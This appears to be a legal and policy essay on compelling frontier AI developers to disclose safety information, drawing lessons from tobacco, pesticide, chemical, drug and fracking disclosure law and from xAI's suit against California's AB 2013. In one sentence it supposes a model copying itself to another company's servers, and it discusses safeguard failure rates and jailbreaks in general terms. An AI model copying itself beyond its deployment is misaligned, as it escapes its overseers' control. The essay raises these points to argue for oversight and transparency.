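In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law that required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's added ingredients, in descending order of quantity. The state could publish a list if there was a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that publication "could reduce risks to public health" and the state Attorney General advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking. The companies sued before handing over any lists, and a federal appeals court struck the law down in *Philip Morris Incorporated v. F Reilly*, with Torruella (2002) writing the lead opinion.

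The companies had a strong trade secret claim. They had spent millions of dollars developing formulas for brands that were sometimes worth billions, and had tried and failed to work out each other's recipes by chemical analysis. Massachusetts did not dispute that publishing the lists brand by brand would probably destroy the formulas' secrecy.

Two of the three judges ruled for the companies, but for different reasons. Judge Torruella weighed the three factors the Supreme Court listed in *Monsanto*. He thought the companies' expectations and economic losses might not be enough alone, but he ruled for them because the state would destroy valuable secrets entirely in exchange for a speculative benefit. Judge Selya read *Monsanto* more strictly. In his view, once an owner reasonably expects a secret to stay secret, publication is a taking and the state must pay. Holland & Knight (2004), a law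 firm, notes that the dissenting judge accepted Torruella's three-part test, so two of the three judges rejected Selya's reading. This is good for regulators, since Selya's approach, Torruella warned, would cast doubt on many statutes that let agencies release trade secrets when public health requires it.

*Monsanto* and *Reilly* differ partly in timing. Monsanto was complaining about data it had already filed, mostly without any promise of secrecy. The tobacco companies had not yet handed over their lists and were challenging the demand itself. In Torruella's view, Massachusetts could not remove their expectation of secrecy just by announcing in a law that it would publish the lists. Advance notice therefore gives a legislature less protection than *Monsanto* alone suggests, because a company can challenge the terms before it complies.

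The companies also received different things in return. Monsanto got a registration and a period in which competitors could not use its data. The tobacco companies got only permission to keep selling a legal product, and Torruella held that a state cannot make a company give up its trade secrets for that. The contrast is less sharp than he suggested, since a pesticide registration is also mainly permission to sell, but the period of exclusive use is a more convincing difference.

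Finally, Massachusetts had set a very low standard for publication, because almost any disclosure "could" reduce a health risk. The pesticide statute, by contrast, normally kept manufacturing processes confidential and allowed their release only if necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk.

Torruella pointed to two states with laws that the tobacco companies obeyed without complaint. Texas collected a full ingredient list for each brand but kept trade secrets confidential. Minnesota required companies to report publicly whether their products contained particular substances, including arsenic, formaldehyde and lead. He suggested that Minnesota's approach might even protect health better than publishing everything, because a dangerous ingredient could get lost in a long list.

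The companies also did not challenge the Massachusetts law's requirement to report each brand's nicotine yield, which the state could publish under the same conditions as the ingredients. Nicotine yield is hazard information, since it describes what the product delivers to the smoker. The companies sued only over the ingredient list, which came close to revealing the recipe.

American frontier developers do not need a licence to release a model, so a disclosure law gives them nothing comparable to a pesticide registration. In that respect they are more like the tobacco companies than Monsanto. *Reilly* binds only federal courts in Puerto Rico and most of New England, and only one judge fully agreed with its lead opinion, but developers would cite it anywhere. A law that made them publish their training recipes because this "could" improve safety would be vulnerable to a legal challenge. Lawmakers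 could instead combine the Minnesota and Texas approaches by requiring developers to publish how often their safeguards fail and to send the recipes to a regulator in confidence.

A state also has to raise its objections in court. Under *Monsanto*, the usual remedy is compensation, but the appeals court left in place an order blocking the Massachusetts law. Torruella explained that Massachusetts had never objected to the order on that ground.

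### Publishing data but limiting who can use them

The pesticide statute protects a company's investment in safety data even after the public has seen them. Under the terms Congress set in 1978, which the U.S. Supreme Court quotes, when a company registered a pesticide with a new active ingredient, EPA could not use its data to support a competitor's application for ten years after the first registration unless the company agreed. Outside that exclusive period, a competitor could rely on the data until 15 years after the original filing, but only if it offered to pay. If they could not agree on a price, either company could start binding arbitration. Once both periods had ended, anyone could rely on the data for free.

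Suppose a manufacturer filed its studies in 1980 and EPA registered the new ingredient in 1982. Competitors would need the manufacturer's permission to rely on the studies until 1992. From then until 1995, they could rely on the studies if they paid the manufacturer, and after that they could do so for free. Meanwhile, a doctor or farmer could ask EPA for the safety results. Congress wanted to spare companies from repeating expensive tests and to help new competitors enter the market. Drug law gives clinical trial data similar periods of exclusivity.

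This works because every competitor has to apply to EPA, and EPA can see whose data an application relies on. Competitors can be allowed to read the studies because reading them does not get a product registered. But the protection doesn't apply abroad, where a company could use published American data to seek registration. That is presumably why the statute bars EPA from giving data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the consent of the company that submitted them.

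Publishing AI training techniques and restricting competitors' use of them would not work. A competitor benefits from a technique as soon as its engineers understand it, and needs no regulator's approval to use it. Outsiders could rarely tell from the finished model whether the competitor had used the technique. A developer accused of using a published technique could also say, often truthfully, that its staff had thought of it independently.

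Limits on use could be more helpful for safety evidence if a future law required developers to submit it before releasing a model. For example, a small company might adapt a model whose weights anyone can download and want to rely on the original developer's tests for biological risk. The regulator could publish the test results immediately but require the company to pay the developer to rely on them, so the developer would recover some of its testing costs.

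Even then, the benefit would be modest. Tests of one frontier model reveal little about a competitor's model, whereas two pesticides with the same active ingredient have much the same toxicity. The scheme would mostly help with adapted versions of the same model. The period of exclusivity would also have to be far shorter than ten years, because developers replace their models quickly. For methods, a legislature still has to choose between confidentiality and compensation.

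### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The most important test of these principles for AI so far concerns California's AB 2013, a consumer law separate from SB 53. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics a summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them and whether it used synthetic data. The law has no size threshold and covers systems released since January 1, 2022.

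xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. It argued that information about its training data is "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. The company said that AB 2013 took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak and was unconstitutionally vague. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would suspend enforcement during the lawsuit. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win.

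Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law on March 4, 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he first rejected the state's argument that xAI had no right to sue. The company had published a brief summary the day after it sued and plainly did not want to reveal more, and California had not ruled out taking action against it.

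The takings claim failed for lack of detail. xAI admitted that many AI companies use overlapping datasets and argued that the differences between them matter commercially. But it did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but objected to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The ruling therefore doesn't establish that AB 2013 is safe from a takings claim. xAI could return with specific evidence, which a court can examine without making it public.

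Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, identifies a better argument for xAI. AB 2013 applies to models released before California passed it, so their developers could not have taken it into account when they chose and assembled the data. Under *Monsanto*, that should strengthen their claim to a reasonable expectation of secrecy. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries without suing. If California accepts those as sufficient, xAI will have to explain why a similar summary would harm it.

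But a summary that reveals nothing to competitors may not inform the public much either. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's disclosure groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. California may be able to defend AB 2013 against the takings claim only by accepting nearly useless summaries.

### How courts judge compelled speech

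The First Amendment claim depends heavily on which test a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law closely fits a compelling interest. Commercial speech usually gets intermediate scrutiny, also called the *Central Hudson* test after a Supreme Court case. Under that test, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test, from another case, *Zauderer*, applies to "purely factual" and uncontroversial information about a company's products or services. A reasonable disclosure requirement usually passes it.

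Bernal first considered who would receive the information. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose it directly to the public, whereas some laws only require companies to report to the government. According to PPC Land, under a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, a requirement to disclose directly to the public generally gets strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. Bernal concluded that AB 2013 probably does regulate commercial speech, because the summaries help people choose between AI products, so he applied intermediate scrutiny.

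xAI argued that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary of training data, which Bernal thought strained credulity. He was less sure whether California had demanded more information than it needed, because neither side had yet produced enough evidence on that. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports, but a possibility is not enough for an injunction. He also found the vagueness claim premature, noting that xAI had complained that the word "dataset" was undefined while using it comfortably throughout its own complaint.

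xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. Bernal has paused the rest of the lawsuit, and developers must still comply with AB 2013. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so even a clear ruling may not settle whether the law is constitutional.

California Attorney General Bonta describes the data summaries the law requires as "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). A supporting brief compares them to ingredient labels and nutrition facts (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, 2026). *xAI v. Bonta* (Knight Institute, 2026) also supports a relaxed test for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. xAI replies that even a partial list of its sources could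 show competitors what data to collect. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Her question is fair because almost any fact about a company could help some customer decide whether to buy from it.

A victory for California would not necessarily protect SB 53. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they inform people who are choosing a product. A report on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon mainly benefits people who might never use the model. Developers could argue that such a report is not commercial speech, and so is subject to strict scrutiny. States could answer that customers also care whether a product is dangerous, and that preventing mass deaths is about as compelling as an interest can be. They would still have to show that the law was closely fitted to that purpose.

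xAI wants courts to limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warns that a ruling on those grounds would also threaten SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, along with many financial, environmental and health disclosure rules.

The type of information matters too. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a California law that requires companies to report their climate-related financial risks, but allowed another that requires them to report their emissions, as King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) explains. At the hearing in January 2026, the judges explored the distinction between standardised factual data and narrative that depends on a company's judgement, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*. An AI incident report or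 test score resembles the emissions figures, while a frontier AI framework is closer to the climate-risk report because it depends more on the developer's judgement.

### Writing a duty that can survive a challenge

A disclosure law should tell developers, before they create the information, what officials may publish and under what conditions. Applying the disclosure duty only to models trained after the law takes effect would avoid one of the better arguments against AB 2013. If older models are dangerous enough to include, the law could require only hazard information about them.

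Drafters should be equally careful about promising secrecy. The 1972 pesticide amendments guaranteed companies confidentiality, and Congress could not withdraw that guarantee for data already on file without risking having to compensate them. California may have made a milder version of this mistake with SB 53's open-ended exemption from public records requests. If the Legislature later wanted to publish old incident reports, developers could argue that they had relied on the exemption. Their argument would be weaker than Monsanto's, because an exemption from records requests is not an express promise never to publish. A new law could avoid the dispute by promising confidentiality unless the regulator makes a specified finding, for example that disclosure is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk of injury.

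The statute should put the duty to give information to the regulator in a separate section from any power to publish it, and say that each can stand without the other. A court could then strike down the publication power and leave the regulator's access in place. Confidential reporting is also easier to defend under both amendments, because it preserves the trade secret and because, under *Stolfi*, a report to the government raises less of a free speech problem than a statement to the public. New York's legislature therefore gave up one of the legally safer parts of the original RAISE Act when it removed officials' access to fuller safety protocols.

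Before the regulator publishes something that a developer has marked as a trade secret, the developer should have a short, fixed period to object and go to court. The 1972 pesticide statute allowed this. Massachusetts also gave tobacco companies 60 days' notice and suspended publication if they sued, but a court still struck down its law because the standard for publication was so weak. A right to object is most useful when the judge has a meaningful standard to apply. A disclosure law also needs an emergency exception, so that a developer can't use the objection period to delay a warning about an imminent danger.

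Mandatory public disclosures should be as factual as possible. The law can require a developer to report which tests it ran, whether the safeguards were on, what the results were and how they compare with the limits in its own framework. It should not make the developer declare that its model threatens humanity, or adopt the state's opinion on any other disputed question. If the regulator thinks the results are alarming, it can publish that conclusion under its own name.

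The legislature should also record why the public needs each kind of information. xAI argued that AB 2013 was really aimed at bias in AI models, but PPC Land reports that Bernal found language to that effect only in a labour group's advocacy documents, not in the statute or any legislator's statement. A clear statement of purpose makes such arguments harder. In a frontier AI law, that statement should explain how publishing a particular test result or incident would help people outside the company prevent harm.

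## Deciding which safety facts may never be secret

The American state AI laws let a developer redact any kind of information, even a test result or an account of an incident, if it can cite one of the permitted grounds. Chemical and drug laws instead identify safety information that a company may not keep secret, however valuable the secrecy is, and protect most of the rest. An official applying such a law only has to decide what kind of information a passage contains, which is usually easier than working out what a competitor would pay for it.

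### Health and safety studies of chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires companies to notify EPA before they manufacture a new chemical. The 1972 pesticide amendments had raised the question of whether a company could claim an entire safety study as a trade secret, and Congress wrote section 14(b) of the new act with that dispute in mind, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond (2018).

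Section 14(b), now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, removes health and safety studies from the act's protection for confidential business information. It applies to chemicals already on the market and to new ones that companies must notify EPA about. EPA may not cite commercial sensitivity to refuse a Freedom of Information Act request for such a study. The act still protects the proportions of ingredients in a mixture and information that discloses how a company makes or processes a chemical.

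If a company tests whether a solvent damages rats' lungs, the public can obtain the doses, measurements and conclusions, but not the reaction conditions the company uses to make the solvent. Congress drew this line about 50 years ago, and it is close to the distinction between hazard information and method information.

The name of the chemical has caused the most trouble, because it can be both safety information and a trade secret. A finding that an unnamed substance causes cancer is of little use to someone who works with it, but the name may tell competitors what to copy. Beveridge & Diamond argue that Congress meant to protect confidential chemical identities while releasing the studies. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, had made a similar argument in January 2012. Earthjustice (2012), an environmental law group, objected that the council was replacing the statute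 with a balancing test, and argued that the name is public unless it reveals a process or the make-up of a mixture. The statute's current text protects molecular structures only when they disclose a process, which favours Earthjustice. A company that keeps the name secret must supply a generic name that describes the structure as specifically as practicable.

Section 14(d)(3) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires EPA to disclose confidential information, including genuine trade secrets, if it finds that people's health or the environment would otherwise face an unreasonable risk. EPA may not consider costs when judging that risk.

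### How EPA withheld the studies anyway

The advocacy groups Earthjustice and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) examined 204 of the roughly 1,100 applications that companies filed for new chemicals between August 2016 and April 2019. Earthjustice's *EPA’s Secret Chemical Problem, Unveiled* reports that EPA had withheld or redacted hundreds of health and safety studies, including 150 withheld in full. For about 50 of the chemicals, EPA also withheld the safety data sheets, which contain handling instructions for workers.

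One application was for a new PFAS, one of a class of chemicals that can persist for decades in the environment and the human body. EPA scientists had warned that this one might cause respiratory illness and damage DNA. The agency approved it without restrictions in April 2019 and withheld almost every document the company submitted.

The two groups were in a legal dispute with EPA over these practices, and the count reflects their own reading of the law. A court might have upheld some of the partial redactions, but it is hard to see how it could have upheld 150 complete ones, since the exceptions cover only particular details within a study. EPA had reviewed very few of the companies' secrecy claims, so it was unlikely to challenge a company that claimed too much.

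EPA also withheld studies behind its own conclusions. In November 2018 it published a draft finding that Pigment Violet 29 was safe, but kept all 24 studies it had relied on confidential. Denison (2018) pointed out in *The Trump EPA's latest TSCA gift to the chemical industry is illegal* that the draft did not even mention section 14(b). The public got manufacturers' summaries of most of the studies and nothing on four of them. EPA released the studies the next year. Its final evaluation in January 2021 found that most uses of the pigment posed an unreasonable risk to workers, though probably more because of new data on the pigment than because the old studies had been released.

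Denison, an EDF scientist, also noted how few tests anyone had done on the pigment. There were no data on long-term effects. A law that requires companies to publish their studies, but doesn't require them to do any, gives them a reason to do fewer.

### What counts as a study

Companies can also escape a ban on secrecy if the law narrowly defines the information it covers. In 2023 EPA issued a rule that excluded several kinds of information from its definition of a health and safety study, including the company's name, its product development and marketing plans, and the laboratory's name if the company owned it or was closely affiliated with it. EDF challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington, arguing that the "study" was the whole document.

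EDF lost in December 2024, when Edwards (2024), writing for all three judges in *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, held that a study is the evaluation of a chemical's effects and the data behind it. He relied on the statutory definition, which covers "any study of any effect" on health or the environment, and on a clause that keeps confidential information protected when it appears alongside public information. That clause would serve little purpose if everything in a study document were automatically public. He accepted that the omitted details might help readers, but held that usefulness alone doesn't make them part of the study.

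This is a reasonable reading of the text, but it awkwardly lets a manufacturer hide the laboratory's name when the laboratory is its own, which a reader would want to know when deciding whether to trust the study. A drafter who wants the public to know who did a test and under what conditions should therefore list those facts explicitly.

The court also held that the act generally permits EPA to publish information that isn't confidential, but doesn't require it to. Section 14(b) prevents EPA from using commercial grounds to refuse a request for a study, but doesn't require it to put the study online. Earthjustice and EDF had to collect many files in person or wait weeks for them by post. An AI law should require the developer or regulator to publish the listed facts by a set deadline.

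### The drug trials that forced a change

Drug regulators had to deal with the same problem after companies gave doctors a misleading picture of trials whose full results only the companies and regulators could see.

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested the antidepressant paroxetine on teenagers with depression. Of the 275 patients in Study 329, 93 took paroxetine and the rest took an older antidepressant or a placebo. Paroxetine did no better than the placebo on either of the main measures the researchers had chosen in advance. In a 1998 internal memo, company staff warned that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work. The 2001 journal article on the study called the drug generally well tolerated and effective, based on measures the researchers had not originally specified.

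New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, and the company settled and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. But a summary would not have revealed everything wrong with Study 329. Joanna Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial for the *BMJ* in 2015, using the full study report and many of the individual patient records. They counted 11 patients on paroxetine with suicidal or self-harming behaviour. The 2001 article had reported five, under the heading "emotional lability".

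The second case involved much more public money. Governments stockpiled the flu drug oseltamivir, sold as Tamiflu, partly because an analysis of ten trials by its maker, Roche, suggested that it prevented serious complications. Only two of the ten had appeared in medical journals. Reviewers from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, began asking Roche for the full reports in 2009 and did not get them until 2013. Their 2014 review found that oseltamivir shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, but found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

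Other researchers, funded indirectly by Roche, used patient-level data and concluded in 2015 that the drug did reduce hospital admissions among people with confirmed flu. Access to the evidence did not settle the argument, but it allowed people outside the company to take part, several years after governments had bought the drug.

Neither company needed secrecy to protect a recipe. Both drugs were already on sale, and their patents had disclosed what was in them.

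### Registering a trial before anyone knows the result

American law already treated drug-making methods differently from trial results. Section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act forbids Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials to reveal any method or process entitled to protection as a trade secret. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington held that "trade secret" also has a narrow meaning in the Freedom of Information Act, tied to the process of making a product. Under that definition, safety and effectiveness data are not trade secrets.

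But this did little to make the files public, because trial data could still count as confidential business information. An AI law could fail in the same way if it only declared that test scores are not trade secrets. It also needs to rule out every other ground on which a developer might withhold them.

In 2007 Congress required drug companies and other trial sponsors to publish their own results. They must enter most trials beyond the earliest phase in a public register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and state what they intend to measure. They must normally post the results within a year of collecting the last data on the main measure, though they can delay if the drug is not yet approved. Because the register shows that a trial took place, anyone can notice if its results are missing. It also exposes researchers who change the main measure after seeing the data, as those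 in Study 329 did.

Enforcement was weak. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials with results due, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA had not imposed any. Still, the researchers could use public records to identify each late trial by name, which nobody could have done before the register existed.

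### How Europe rules on redactions

In 2007 two Danish researchers asked the European Medicines Agency for trial reports on two anti-obesity drugs. The agency refused because it wanted to protect the manufacturers' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman examined the reports and in 2010 found nothing commercially confidential in them. The agency then started releasing trial reports on request.

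Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, the agency publishes the reports without waiting for a request. The policy covers approved drugs, rejected drugs and applications that companies have withdrawn. Readers must agree not to use the material to seek approval for their own products, which gives the company some protection against competitors even after publication.

A company that wants to redact a passage marks it and justifies the redaction in writing. Agency staff accept or reject each proposal. The company can respond and, if they still disagree, ask the EU courts to stop publication. The agency presumes that clinical data are generally not commercially confidential, but it is more willing to accept redactions of details like an unpublished laboratory method or plans for future development.

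In the policy's first year, the agency published about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines. It accepted 24% of the redactions that companies proposed on commercial grounds, and only 0.01% of the published pages contained one. The low acceptance rate suggests that when companies can choose their own redactions, as frontier developers can in California, most of what they remove may not need protection. Companies' inexperience with a new system may partly explain the rate, however.

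Reviewing so many pages takes a lot of staff time. The agency suspended most publication in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. Except for Covid-19 products, it did not resume publication until September 2023.

PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health challenged the agency's decisions to release their reports on request. PTC's was a trial report on a muscular dystrophy drug, and MSD's were toxicology reports on a flea and tick treatment. Both companies argued that the law should presume such reports to be confidential in their entirety. In January 2020 the EU Court of Justice rejected both appeals, against the advice of its Advocate General. It held that a company must explain how disclosing specific passages would harm its commercial interests, and that the risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. A developer that blacks out half a page of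 a safety report for "security and commercial reasons" would not meet that standard.

### Rejection letters in the United States

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug in its present form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. For decades it kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, so investors, doctors and patients relied on whatever the company chose to announce. The EMA, by contrast, must publish its reasons for refusing a drug, as Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) notes.

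Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA, who could read both the letters and the announcements, published a comparison in the *BMJ* in 2015. They checked whether company press releases mentioned each of the 687 reasons the FDA gave in 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013. The press releases mentioned 93 of them, or 14%. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13 the release mentioned none of the FDA's reasons. The FDA asked for a new clinical trial in 32 letters, and 13 of those companies didn't mention the request. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one company disclosed this.

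Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, object that these figures lack context because the researchers counted every reason equally, regardless of its importance or whether securities law required the company to tell investors. Karst and Torrente, who are industry lawyers, also suspected the FDA of building a case for a policy it had wanted since at least 2010. They are right that 14% may exaggerate the problem, because a press release can reasonably leave out a minor manufacturing query, but a higher death rate is not minor. What matters to investors is also a poor guide to what patients need to know, especially when they are deciding whether to join another trial of the same drug.

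Companies disclose even less when the FDA refuses to consider an application. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies disclosed 16 of 103 such refusals and 5% of the reasons for them.

The FDA began publishing rejection letters in July 2025 with a batch of more than 200. Eglovitch (2025) explains in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that this was a smaller change than it appeared, since all of those drugs had later won approval and most of the letters were already public. The FDA took a bigger step in September 2025, when it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly, with trade secrets and confidential commercial information removed but company names left in.

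The policy seems to have changed some companies' behaviour. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reports that Disc, a biotechnology company, published its own rejection letter alongside its announcement in February 2026. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warns corporate clients that investors and enforcement officials can now compare their statements with the FDA's reasons. A company that expects this comparison has a good reason to be candid.

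The FDA has redacted some drug rejection letters too heavily and others too lightly. BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* reports that the letter about a gene therapy from Rocket Pharmaceuticals was mostly blacked out and revealed nothing new. But an unnamed drug company complained in a formal petition in April 2026 that the FDA had left confidential material visible in other letters, including those to Lykos Therapeutics and Stealth BioTherapeutics, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The company wanted companies to have more say before publication. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* recounts that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb had earlier given up on publishing the letters because of the staff time redaction would take, and said industry objections were never the issue.

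The FDA stopped publishing complete response letters after the petition. It resumed on July 10 with 14 letters (Fierce Biotech, 2026), but appeared to have stopped again by November 12 (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

The FDA's policy of releasing rejection letters is easy to interrupt because its legal basis is weak. One of the agency's own regulations forbids it to disclose that an unapproved application exists (Jungman, 2025), and releasing a rejection letter does that. The agency has proposed a rule to remove the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, and in April its commissioner, who has since left, asked Congress for explicit authority to release the letters. CSPI (2026), a consumer group that Lurie went on to lead, thinks the FDA could probably carry out all 32 of its transparency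 recommendations without new legislation, but that clearer statutes would help with 16. The stop-start release of the rejection letters is a good reason to put the list of unprotectable facts in the AI disclosure statute itself.

### What fracking companies lost, and what rivers gained

Economists have measured both the commercial cost and the public benefit of compulsory disclosure in hydraulic fracturing (fracking), in which oil and gas companies inject water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. Starting around 2010, many American states required these companies to publish the chemicals used in each well, which the companies said would expose trade secrets.

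Fetter, Steck, Timmins and Wrenn tested that claim in Pennsylvania in a 2018 working paper, *Learning by Viewing?* They knew which chemicals companies had used before the information became public, and when competitors gained access to it. After disclosure, companies' choices of chemicals became more alike, which fits imitation. Companies that chose carefully which rivals to copy got more productive wells. But the most productive companies, whose ideas were most worth copying, then innovated less. The claimed trade secrets were therefore valuable, and publishing them did harm that could grow over time.

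Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon studied the benefits of disclosure by measuring salts typical of fracking pollution in rivers and streams. Concentrations fell by 9% to 14% after states introduced disclosure rules. Companies spilled less, used fewer hazardous chemicals and polluted less per unit of gas or oil produced. The researchers attribute these changes largely to public pressure, because local groups and journalists could now link particular wells to particular chemicals. Several states were changing other drilling rules in the same period, so disclosure may not explain all of the improvement.

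One result concerns the productivity of wells and the other the saltiness of rivers, so we can't simply subtract one from the other. The states also allowed trade secret exemptions, and EPA found in 2015 that more than 70% of the disclosures in the main national register withheld at least one ingredient. The water still improved, which suggests that incomplete disclosure can be useful.

The comparison with fracking is more encouraging for frontier AI than the Pennsylvania result alone suggests. A fracking chemical is both a hazard and part of the recipe, so states could hardly disclose the hazard without disclosing some of the recipe. A safeguard's failure rate reveals much less about how to build a model. Where hazard and method do overlap, fracking regulators have partly solved the problem by letting a company list all the chemicals in a well without saying which commercial additive each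 one came from. An AI developer could likewise publish the combined results of several safeguards without showing what each one contributes.

### A list for frontier AI

An AI law could follow the structure of section 14(b) by listing facts that developers must publish and making an exception for information about methods. The table gives a possible list.

| Subject | What the developer must publish | What it may still withhold |
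|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Each test it planned or ran, the model version, who did the testing, whether safeguards were on, the result and the developer's own danger threshold | Test questions, the model's answers and training methods |
| Safeguard failures | How often harmful requests succeeded, for each broad type of harm, with the testers' skill, time and number of attempts | Working attack prompts and the design of the safeguard |
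| Incidents | What the model did, who or what it harmed, when the developer found out and what it changed | Open security flaws, personal details and engineering analysis useful to competitors |
| Broken commitments | Which part of its frontier AI framework it did not follow, and for how long | Method information in the explanation |
| Official objections | Any formal finding by a regulator that the model or its safeguards are inadequate | Passages that the regulator agrees reveal a method |

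The list includes test conditions because a result means little without them. A filter may stop 99% of harmful requests when testers type them plainly but only 60% when experts spend a week trying to get around it. A developer that published only the first figure would be repeating what the paroxetine researchers did when they chose favourable measures. To prevent this, the law could require developers to tell the regulator, before testing begins, which tests they will run and which results they would consider dangerous. The public would see that plan along with the results.

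Incident reports should describe what happened in ordinary words. Study 329 reported suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", and a developer could similarly report a model that copied itself to another company's servers as "unexpected agentic behaviour". California would also have to narrow its public records exemption for these reports.

A model's name raises the same difficulty as a chemical's name. If the model is on sale, its name should be public, because customers can't act on a warning about an unnamed product. For an unreleased model, a generic description such as "a general-purpose model in internal use since March" would usually be enough for a limited period. The law could require the name after release or after six months, whichever comes first.

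Developers could still avoid publishing bad results by testing less, just as a manufacturer has none to publish for a pigment it never tested. The law therefore needs to require a minimum set of tests, or at least require developers to list the obvious tests they have not done. Such a list would show, for example, that a developer had not tested whether its model can help with biological weapons.

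A developer might still bring a takings claim over its test scores, but under *Monsanto* and *Reilly* the claim would be fairly weak if the law announced its terms before the tests and did not require the developer to disclose its methods.

### Results that help attackers

The most serious objection to such a list is that some safety results would be useful to criminals, terrorists or hostile governments. A toxicology report on a pigment is little use to attackers, but a report that one model's safeguards fail twice as often as another's would help them choose which model to use. A detailed breakdown is worse because it can also show them which questions to ask. If a filter catches nearly every question about nerve agents but misses many about toxins, publishing both figures reveals the gap.

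Attackers can discover some of this themselves once a model is available, and many share what they learn. But a developer may have had specialists test thousands of requests an amateur would never think of, so it isn't safe to assume its results are common knowledge.

Publishing rates only for broad categories, such as all biological and chemical questions together, removes much of the danger. The exact prompts and the model's harmful answers would stay permanently confidential. An attacker would then learn that the safeguards sometimes fail, which is true of every model so far, but not how to make them fail.

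If a result exposes a specific flaw that the developer can fix, it makes sense to delay publishing it for a short time. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, software companies often get about 90 days to fix a flaw, and an AI law could use the same period. The regulator would receive the result immediately, and only the regulator could extend the delay, giving its reasons in writing.

Delaying disclosure is harder to defend when the developer can't fix the flaw, which is common with jailbreaks. Waiting then protects only the developer, while its customers keep using a product with a defect they don't know about. The same applies to a model whose weights anyone can download. People can remove its safeguards altogether, and the developer can't recall the copies, so publishing a failure rate helps attackers little but could persuade a hospital or a school to choose a different model.

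Some rare results may be dangerous to publish even as a single sentence, such as the fact that a particular model has found a much easier way to make a known pathogen. An absolute duty to publish them would be reckless. The regulator should be able to postpone publication if it makes a specific written finding and sets a date by which it must review the decision. It should announce each postponement, even if it can't reveal the subject. The developer should not have this power, because it would be deciding whether to publish the worst news about its own product.

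## Sorting a report into tiers of access

A list of facts that developers must publish leaves out a lot of material that somebody outside the company should see but the public shouldn't, such as the full log of a safeguard failure. In the EU, the AI Office gets a full report and the public gets a summary where necessary. But a state emergency planner, a university researcher and a hospital that uses a model may all need more than the summary, and each needs something different. American chemical regulators have given similar readers their own tiers of access since the 1980s.

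### Reading rooms for accident scenarios

By June 21, 1999, many American plants that held dangerous chemicals had to send EPA a plan that included worst-case accident scenarios and estimated how far a toxic or flammable cloud could travel. EPA originally intended to put the scenarios on the internet. *EPA Takes "Right to Know" to an Extreme*, a critique from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, cites an EPA contractor's estimate that this would increase the risk of terrorism sevenfold. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the original risk, which may have been very small. Greenpeace said in 2001 that no foreign terrorist had ever attacked an American chemical plant, according to Multinational Monitor.

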